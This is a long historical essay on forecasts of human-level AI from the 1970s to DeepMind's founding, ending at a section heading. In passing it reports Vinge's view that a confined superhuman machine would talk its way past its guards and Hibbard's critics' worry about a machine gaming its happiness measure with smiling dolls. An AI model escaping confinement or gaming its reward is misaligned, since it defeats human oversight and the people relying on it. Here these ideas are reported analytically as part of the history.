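Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, answered in the same volume that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He called the failure of the wilder forecasts irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He wrote that it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in 25 years what evolution took a million years to produce. But he also thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the American, and advised against spending a large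 sum on it immediately.

The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a rather pernicious label. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. Aerodynamics, he argued, connects the study of birds with the design of aeroplanes, not the building of wind tunnels. Similarly, a theory of intelligence joined categories A and C, though he admitted that this theory was still primitive.

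In June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate from the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, began with old predictions that robots would compete with people by 2000. In *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) planned to argue that AI studies intellectual mechanisms independently of their uses and of how brains work. He noted that Lighthill had not considered this possibility, even to reject it.

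McCarthy (1990) recalled an exchange with Lighthill that was not broadcast. McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, which left McCarthy "completely floored". If McCarthy remembered this correctly, Lighthill was as impatient with slow progress in his own subject as in AI, and would probably have judged category B harshly even if nobody had made a rash prediction about it.

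### Whether failed forecasts caused the cuts

Lighthill's report only partly supports the popular account of the 1970s, in which AI researchers promised too much, Lighthill exposed them, and governments stopped paying. The failed forecasts made his case against category B more persuasive, but it did not depend on them. He wrote that all three categories had disappointed their researchers' hopes, yet he wanted to support the other two, so a missed forecast was not enough to condemn a line of research. He conceded that it might be fairer to judge category B by its achievements than by early expectations, but justified using those expectations by saying that some people were still making "wild predictions". Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, identifies his main motive as a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems.

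The Council's reasons are harder to establish. Agar found that it had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report was supposed to be independent. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. If so, the Council wanted the cut before Lighthill wrote anything about predictions. There were also quarrels at Edinburgh. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI research there to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise it while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

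Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left the decisions to the Council's committees, which also had contrary advice from a panel of computer specialists that had recently recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Still, the report clearly did damage. An overview published with the online edition of the Lighthill Report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the Council. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says that the government ended support at all but two universities on the basis of the report. The missed dates therefore contributed to the British cuts, but there is no good evidence that they were the main cause.

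The United States cut funding for different reasons, and one of its cuts came before Lighthill's report. In 1966 a government advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. Federal agencies then stopped funding machine translation. This is the best example of disappointed expectations leading to a cut, but the expectations were for one practical product, not human-level intelligence.

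The second American change began with the Vietnam War. Members of Congress feared that the military had too much power over university research, so they barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without direct military relevance. Histories often call this restriction the Mansfield Amendment, and Haigh dates it to 1973. ARPA had reportedly been spending more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, so the rule mattered a great deal to the laboratories there. But it applied to every science ARPA funded and would have hurt basic AI research even if all of Simon's predictions had come true.

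### The disputed slump and the silence about dates

Historians disagree about whether the later 1970s were a slump. Many accounts describe a first "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980, but the British cuts are better documented than any general collapse. Haigh points out that the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, dates its "boomtimes" from about 1975. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and a few famous laboratories could have lost grants while the subject spread to other universities. Haigh acknowledges this possibility, and suspects that people from those laboratories shaped how the field remembers the decade.

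Muehlhauser concludes from histories of AI that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines arriving within a few decades, partly because they had learned from the failure of the early predictions. When large-scale funding returned in the early 1980s, the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow task. Some older researchers warned younger ones not to promise too much.

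Lighthill had used the missed dates to argue against funding research, and said nothing about whether anyone should prepare for its success. But the new caution probably made preparation harder to propose too, since a researcher who wanted safeguards against human-level machines first had to say that such machines might be coming. Michie still asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications, and Powell records that he failed to arrange a second conference in 1974, 1975 or 1976 because he lacked money and participants. Muehlhauser knows of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when human-level machines would arrive.

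## Forecasts from computer hardware and the first public calls for restraint, 1988–2009

Few experts discussed dates for human-level machines after 1973, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept publishing forecasts. He estimated the brain's computing power, then estimated when a computer that powerful would be cheap. This method, hardware extrapolation, used a price trend that anyone could check instead of a guess about the progress of research. Vernor Vinge, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil used versions of it, and by 2000 people were citing such dates as reasons to stop or regulate research.

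### Moravec's calculation

In the early 1970s Moravec was programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of images, and he found it hopelessly slow even for that. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec judged that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million, that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". It did not come in the 1980s, and by 1988, in his book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030.

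In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) set out the calculation in full, measuring computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

1. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
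3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of its tissue works about as hard, matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second.
4. A machine that does what people do makes economic sense only if it costs less than they do, which Moravec took to mean about $1,000 for its "brain".

A personal computer in 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, a millionth of the speed Moravec thought was needed to match the human brain. Closing that gap would take about 20 doublings. If computers doubled in power every year, as Moravec thought they were then doing, they would close it around 2017. At the 1980s pace of a doubling every 18 months, they would close it around 2027, and at the earlier pace of a doubling every two years, around 2037. Moravec predicted that fast enough hardware would arrive in the 2020s.

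Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement only weakly supports Moravec's estimate.

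The forecast date depends heavily on the price in the fourth step. The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. He saw no reason to spend $20 million on "one ersatz-human" when real ones were plentiful. One reader, David Villa, replied that if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, a $30 or $40 million one might exceed it and could help design cheaper machines. Moravec answered that the project would need hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody with money saw the point.

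Moravec's 1998 goal required a hundred times as much computing per dollar as the one in *Mind Children*. In 1988 he had scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion calculations per second for the brain. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this gave a figure ten times as high. He also cut the price from $10,000 to $1,000. With computing per dollar doubling every two years, these changes should have added 13 years to the forecast, but the date stayed at about 2030. Moravec attributed this to new data showing that prices were falling faster than before. This is a fair reason, but it means his date depended at least as much on the pace of the computer industry as on his estimate for the brain.

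### Different brains, similar dates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's figure as the low end of a range. For the high end, he counted signals between neurons, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The result was roughly 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's estimate.

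The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Its speed would have to double about 6 times to reach the low estimate and 16 times to reach the high one. Assuming a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom dated the low estimate to between 2004 and 2008 and the high one to between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use such machines.

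A tenfold change in the brain estimate equals 3.3 doublings of computing power, so it moves the date by three to five years. The thousandfold gap between Bostrom's two figures moves it by 10 to 15. This made the method attractive, because a forecaster could be very wrong about the brain and still not be far wrong about the date. But it works only while computers keep improving at the same rate. If the doubling time stretched to four years, the same thousandfold gap would move the date by 40 years. Bostrom himself thought the trend had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, and his own forecast range extended past that.

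The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Edge in *The Singularity* that he had begun studying technology trends to time his products. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10^16, and his appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, dates a $1,000 computer of that power to around 2023. This estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times Moravec's, but Kurzweil's date was no later because he thought the doubling time for computing power was shrinking. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and one year by the time he wrote.

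Kurzweil expected human-level machines to arrive later than the hardware they needed. He predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test, by conversing like a person, by 2029, and that the "Singularity", a break in history caused by machine intelligence, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the 2045 date. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's purchases would then add 10^26 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so the same annual spending would add a billion times as much. The calculation estimates only the amount of computing, so the claim that this amount would cause a break in history rests on a separate judgement.

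Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a wider range in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for the last thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years. Vinge relied largely on the hardware trend, but he thought greater-than-human intelligence could arise in several ways, including through networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain.

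Vinge also described a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than generally believed, which would leave computers as much as ten orders of magnitude short. A gap that large would take about 33 doublings to close, so at 12 to 18 months per doubling it would close between 2025 and 2042. But if the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

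### The missing software

A computer as powerful as the brain still needs a program, and the hardware trend does not show when someone will write it. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought machines would match human thinking only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. In remarks added to his essay in 2003 and reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still considered his range reasonable, but called the difficulty of organising so much hardware the strongest argument against a singularity. He half-jokingly proposed a law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, an increase from a thousand operations per second to a billion would only triple what a program could do.

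Moravec replied that AI had stalled because the computers its researchers used had stopped getting faster. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines, and a typical program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs then began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

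In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that Moravec's evidence was selective. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these seemed to need fast machines. Those researchers had chosen problems where programs seemed limited by a lack of knowledge, and there was no particular reason for progress on these problems to follow computer power. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would dismiss most researchers and give their computers to the rest.

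Moravec answered with the example of 1,000 researchers whose computers double in power each year and reach human level in year 20. If half of them are dismissed and the others get machines twice as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 19. If only ten remain, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, and so conceded that software takes time and many people. Hanson drew the odd but logical conclusion that, if huge teams lost no efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. A hardware date alone is therefore no reason to start early, either on building the machines or on making them safe.

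Moravec still thought the trial and error was manageable. He calculated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most 10^18 survival experiments, and he thought engineers could copy some of the results. He expected robots to see and move as well as a lizard by 2010. Bostrom hoped that neuroscience would provide the software. Experimenters had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part had become sensitive to visual features. Bostrom inferred that the cortex might use only a few general learning rules and made "a wild guess" that scientists would know enough about them by 2012.

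The later success of deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from examples, supports Moravec's main point, as the computer scientist Bart Selman argued in *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about 2014. Selman said the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime, so those who thought speed was a side issue had misjudged their own field. Moravec had also predicted that companies would train programs on very large computers and then copy the results to many cheaper machines, much as AI companies now do.

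The sceptics were also partly right. Selman's explanation includes data, and cheaper chips did not produce the vast amount of human writing that language models learn from. This fits Hanson's point about knowledge, although programs learned most of it without people having to encode it. Matching the brain's speed also turned out to have no special significance. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, and Bostrom noted that year that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI had followed. Bostrom had also dismissed backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as unsuitable for more than a few thousand neurons, but that method succeeded. Moravec's figure covers the computing needed to run a mind, and training one can take far more, so later forecasters tried to estimate the computing needed for training from biology.

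Several of the dates have now expired.

| Forecast | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: human equivalence | Perhaps the 1980s | Failed |
| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer at 10^14 operations per second | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998: robots with the perception and movement of a lizard | 2010 | Failed |
| Bostrom, 1998: enough neuroscience to supply the software | 2012 | Failed |
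| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer at 10^17 operations per second | 2015–2024 | Met around 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed by a wide margin |

The forecasters predicted hardware much more accurately than machines' abilities. Even Kurzweil's hardware forecast missed partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was high. In 2023 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, close to Moravec's target. Moravec had lost some confidence by 2009, when he wrote that cost reductions had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. But Grace found in 2015 that hardware prices were in line with his earlier forecast.

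The forecasters also differed in how much certainty they claimed. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Bostrom promised to outline the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, which many readers would take as a prediction. In 2008 he explained that he had meant only to give the arguments in favour, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. He still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

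### Joy's proposal to give up research

Most of these forecasters doubted that anyone could stop the machines. Vinge argued that automation gave such an advantage in business and war that banning it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first. He thought that confining a superhuman machine would also fail, since one that thought a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out. He wrote that people could still influence the starting conditions, though it might not be clear how. Bostrom expected that someone would probably build superintelligence even without a guarantee that it would be safe.

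Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion from similar dates. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" was the cover story of *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy expected molecular electronics to keep computers improving at the usual pace for another 30 years, making them a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough to build the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec had described. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make people an endangered species, as Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology*. These technologies differed from others because their products might copy themselves and so escape control. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up research on the most dangerous of them.

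Joy gave the prospect of such computers within about 30 years as part of his reason for wanting to stop, so the essay is good evidence that a hardware forecast influenced him, although the forecast was his own. There is much less evidence that he influenced anyone with the power to stop the research, and no government gave up work on intelligent machines in response. Six months later, Kurzweil (2000) answered in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The two men agreed fairly closely about when the machines would come, but a timeline could not settle their disagreement about whether a ban could work.

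### Hibbard's political movement

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted intelligent machines regulated even though he expected them much later than Kurzweil did. After hearing Kurzweil speak at a conference, Hibbard called Kurzweil's forecast of about 30 years too optimistic and gave his own forecast of about 100 years in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He agreed with Joy that the machines were dangerous but thought voters would never turn down wealth without work. He believed voters would accept rules on how companies designed the machines, as they had for cars and household chemicals.

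Hibbard wanted the law to control what machines are motivated to do. He distrusted fixed rules of conduct because a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He proposed that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic source of reward. These machines would have no interests of their own and would give most attention to the people who needed it most, as a mother does with her children.

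Critics objected that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise people and their happiness better than humans can, and that it should keep relearning how to do so. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a machine could distinguish dolls from people and still make dolls if they scored highly on its built-in measure of happiness.

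In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called for a broad public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, to demand regulation of the machines' motives. Governments would fund approved research so that it could outcompete illegal projects, and sign treaties like those on chemical and biological weapons. The movement would watch financial firms and armed forces in particular, because he thought they were investing the most in AI.

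By then Hibbard thought intelligent machines were likely within the century, and he cited Kurzweil and Moravec, who expected them in its first half. But he worried most about the interval between the machines' first effects on the public and an intelligence explosion. If it was very short, voters would have no time to agree on a policy. He hoped it would be longer, because a machine would need extensive contact with people to learn how the world works. He still wanted the movement to start urgently.

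Hibbard found that the forecasts already mattered for one government programme, the US Social Security system, which pays state pensions and plans 75 years ahead. Its trustees expected the pension fund to run out in 2041. They also expected annual productivity growth to fall to 1.6% by 2013 and stay there until 2079, which would not quite triple output per hour over that period. Moravec, by contrast, expected machines to take over all work and suggested gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Hibbard noted that nobody had raised machine intelligence in the pensions debate, and suspected that politicians either feared ridicule or had never heard of it.

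The movement did not appear. In 2006 Hibbard complained that none of the speakers at the Singularity Summit, a conference on these forecasts, seemed likely to support regulating AI. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he was still asking how to create such a movement. His distant forecast cannot explain the lack of response, since Joy had given a much earlier date and also failed to change policy. The date seems to have had little effect on what Hibbard wanted. He asked for regulation when he expected the machines in a century, and again when he was citing forecasts of half that time.

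### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Selman. According to AAAI, the panel was to consider, among other things, the "nature and timing" of possible successes, including human-level ability. The 25 members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* were nearly all established AI researchers, and included none of the forecasters discussed above.

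The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes. The interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), stressed the difference between the two meetings. The biologists had faced sudden advances and had already paused some experiments, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from outsiders, and the report gives *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it as the example. This is direct evidence that Kurzweil's forecasts helped put the subject on the panel's agenda, though the chairs did not discuss his dates.

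The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Its subgroup on these questions wanted AI researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to direct attention to nearer problems. But the interim report gives no probability or time frame. An event with a 2% chance in 20 years and one with a 20% chance in a century might both count as unlikely but would justify different amounts of preparation. The chairs also did not test the hardware argument, for example by disputing Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power or explaining why software would take longer.

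Although the panelists doubted the dramatic forecasts, they supported some modest, early safety research. They agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely it was. The panelists also recommended work on defences against malicious software that could learn about its victims, even though there was no evidence yet that anyone was building it.

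The panel's clearest legacy was a permanent programme at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the programme of that name directly to the panel. He proposed it early in 2014, and the university accepted in June. A standing committee would commission a report every five years on AI's effects on people and society. Suggested topics included privacy, employment, loss of control, and the accuracy of past predictions about AI. Horvitz still expected that delays in adopting useful AI would do more harm than the dangers some people feared. A hundred-year programme suits almost any timeline, so its founding is weak evidence of which forecast he believed.

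Selman described a larger change of opinion. In 2009, he recalled, the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency, and found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, many AI researchers thought progress was speeding up dramatically, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. More of them thought human-level AI was approaching, but they had not agreed on what to do about it.

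## Founders who acted on their own dates at the Singularity Institute and DeepMind

Joy and Hibbard wanted governments and voters to act on their forecasts, but had little success. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg acted on their own forecasts by helping to found organisations. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than people. Within three years he had decided he did not know enough to do it safely. Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010.

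### Yudkowsky's target dates

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, when he was 17, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's later name. One version of the essay extended the trend in computing speed until it matched an estimate of the brain's processing power, which gave 2021, though Yudkowsky added that he would like to get there sooner. The essay then supposed that doubling the speed of computers always takes two years of work, whether people or machines do it. Machines as capable as people would need two years for the next doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the following doublings would take one year, six months, three months and so on. These intervals never add up to more than four years, however many doublings there are. Like Good's intelligence explosion, the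 argument assumes that improvements don't become harder to find.

By January 2001 Yudkowsky was aiming for 2008, and a reader remarked that his date had once been 2035 and then 2025. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that the date had changed mainly because he had worked out how to build the machine himself on a network of ordinary computers. He had also concluded that the brain needs so many neurons working in parallel only because each is very slow, so fast chips could match it with a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had assumed. If computers doubled in power every two years, that correction alone would make the necessary hardware available 20 to 27 years earlier.

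The change came partly because Yudkowsky had stopped asking how sure he could be that the Singularity would come before he drew a pension, and started asking how soon he had to act to be in time for it. The new question led him to give an earlier date, which he could do even if his underlying forecast stayed the same. He still thought the Singularity might come as late as 2020.

Several of his dates were goals rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky (1999) told a mailing list that "Singularitarians", people working to bring the Singularity about, see goals where futurists see possibilities. That October he posted *The Next 100 Months*, a hoped-for timeline in which the institute, not yet founded, would switch on its machine on 8 January 2008, and the machine would control a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement by ten that morning. In another early post he wrote that he had a target date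 rather than a projection, and that with $100 million a year he would have a reasonable chance of finishing in 2005.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, explained where the target came from. The argument ran roughly as follows.

1. Molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, had an even chance of arriving by 2010 or earlier.
2. A war fought with it would probably kill most people and might kill everyone.
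3. At the current rate of progress, AI would arrive around 2020, too late to prevent that war.
4. AI was easier to speed up than the alternatives, such as copying human minds into computers, which he dated to 2040.
5. Someone should therefore build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

Yudkowsky's deadline thus came from his forecast for nanotechnology. If he had expected nanotechnology in 2040, the same reasoning would have left 20 years to spare. The deadline also discouraged caution about AI. He wrote that people could not be picky about what kind of Singularity they got, and he wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation or evade it, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He thought roughly $100,000 would be enough to start. According to lukeprog, Moravec had made a similar case in 1988, arguing that intelligent machines threatened human existence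 but that a culture without them would eventually fall to a virus or an asteroid. Moravec's argument did not depend on a deadline, because it concerned dangers that would arrive sooner or later.

*The Plan to Singularity* is the best kind of evidence because it proposes an institution and gives forecast dates as the reason. But Yudkowsky's later account in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) weakens it. He recalled noticing in 1997 or 1998 that nanotechnology could cause human extinction, and then deciding to pursue AI at full speed so that it would be developed before nanotechnology. He had already planned to pursue AI this way, "but now, with a different reason." The forecast may have set the pace and the budget, but it does not explain why he wanted to build AI.

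### From speed to safety

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. Its tax filings listed its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so safety was part of the aim from the start. The institute also aimed for speed. When it gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity, and that it was starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects.

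Yudkowsky's interest in friendliness was a change of mind. He recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 1997 he had believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right and would understand it better than people could. That belief implied that safety work was unnecessary and that every year of delay was a loss. By 2001 he held that designers had to make the machine benevolent, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features meant to achieve this. He was still working towards a date of about 2008.

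The larger change came late in 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described looking back at his 1997 proposals and realising that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed him and everyone else. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He now thought those arguments had seemed sound only because he did not understand the problem, and that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

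He stopped because he had changed his mind about how hard it was to build a machine that would not kill people, which made the deadline irrelevant to him. His account does not mention a later forecast for the machine or a delay in nanotechnology. If anything, the early date had kept him from stopping sooner, because he had feared losing a race.

Legg objected in a comment on the essay that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that anyone who tried to make AI friendly without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He thought a small group that insisted on solving the harder problem first was unlikely to finish before others, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that researchers had to stop thinking about their rivals and the "ticking clock" to see what the problem required.

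Invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose a careful project has a 10% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance that its machine is safe, while a hasty version has a 40% chance of finishing first and a 20% chance of safety. If rivals' machines have a 5% chance of being safe, the overall chance of a good outcome is 12.5% with care and 11% with haste. If an earlier arrival date cuts the careful project's chance of finishing first to 5%, its total falls to 8.75% and haste looks better. But Yudkowsky did not think the hasty machine had a 20% chance of being safe. If the true figure is near zero, the total with haste is about 3%, and care is better however soon the rivals finish. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless competitor could be sound in principle, but that people went wrong when they applied the idea in a biased way.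 Founders seem especially likely to be biased when estimating the safety of their own machines.

By 2011 the Singularity Institute said that it existed to ensure that advanced machine intelligence benefited society. Its case also no longer depended on a near date. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarised its position as some chance of a vastly superhuman AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. That range was too wide to support a plan to finish by 2010, but it could still support research into safety.

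### Yudkowsky's refusal to forecast and the bet with Caplan

Yudkowsky later stopped publishing dates. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he spoke of working to an unknown deadline. He has compared exchanging timelines to exchanging star signs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he attacked attempts to derive dates from the brain, including his own early method.

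Critics reply that Yudkowsky has made forecasts anyway, and their main example is a bet. The economist Bryan Caplan had doubted his warnings, although Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice". In 2017 the two bet on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky could not collect if humanity were extinct. If humanity survives to that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

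The bet is a forecast, but it does not give a reliable probability, because it is also a loan. Yudkowsky has the use of the money in the meantime, at an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Without the loan, the even odds would imply a 50% chance of extinction within 13 years, and human-level machines would presumably have to come first. With it, someone who could earn 3% above inflation would break even if the chance of extinction were 27%. Someone who could earn 6% would expect to profit even without believing in any danger, and American shares have historically returned about that or slightly more. The sum is also trivial, and Yudkowsky joked that he was hoping to save the world by exploiting Caplan's record of winning bets.

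Yudkowsky's other remarks matter more. In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten. The child would start kindergarten around September 2028, so if "a fair chance" means 50%, that was his median date for extinction. He also told forecasters who expected transformative AI around 2050 that their dates were too late. Yudkowsky defends this by saying that "I don't know" is better than a great deal of detailed error, and that he gave a direction only because people insisted. That is a fair reason not to publish a probability distribution, but "sooner than you think" is still a forecast, and without a distribution critics have very little to score.

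### Legg's distribution

Legg was much more explicit. At the end of 2009 he wrote on his blog that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for ten years, and that he had now tried to be more precise. His most likely year was still 2025, but his average was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. The median of such a curve lies between its peak and its average, which puts his at about 2027. Earlier in 2011, however, he had told an interviewer on LessWrong that the chance of human-level machine intelligence was 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The two forecasts have similar medians, but the interview gave more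 weight to late dates. If the 10% outside his 2009 range was split evenly between earlier and later dates, that forecast gave a 5% chance of a date after 2036, while the interview gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050. His central date has been unusually stable. In October 2023 he still gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2028, and in November 2026, Digg reported, he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%.

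He gave the fullest account of his reasons in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2001, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make any algorithm that improved with more computing and data more valuable, which would give people a strong incentive to look for such algorithms, and he expected them to succeed. He also expected machines to eventually train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

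This argument is better than an extrapolation from hardware alone because it also gives a reason to expect the software. But it only gives a reason to expect that people will search for the algorithm, and a strong incentive does not guarantee that anyone will find it by a given year. Legg also gave this account after large language models had succeeded by roughly this route, so he may have made it neater in hindsight. The blog posts do prove that he had the date long before then.

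In 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No single system did all of this by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in 2022.

### The founding of DeepMind

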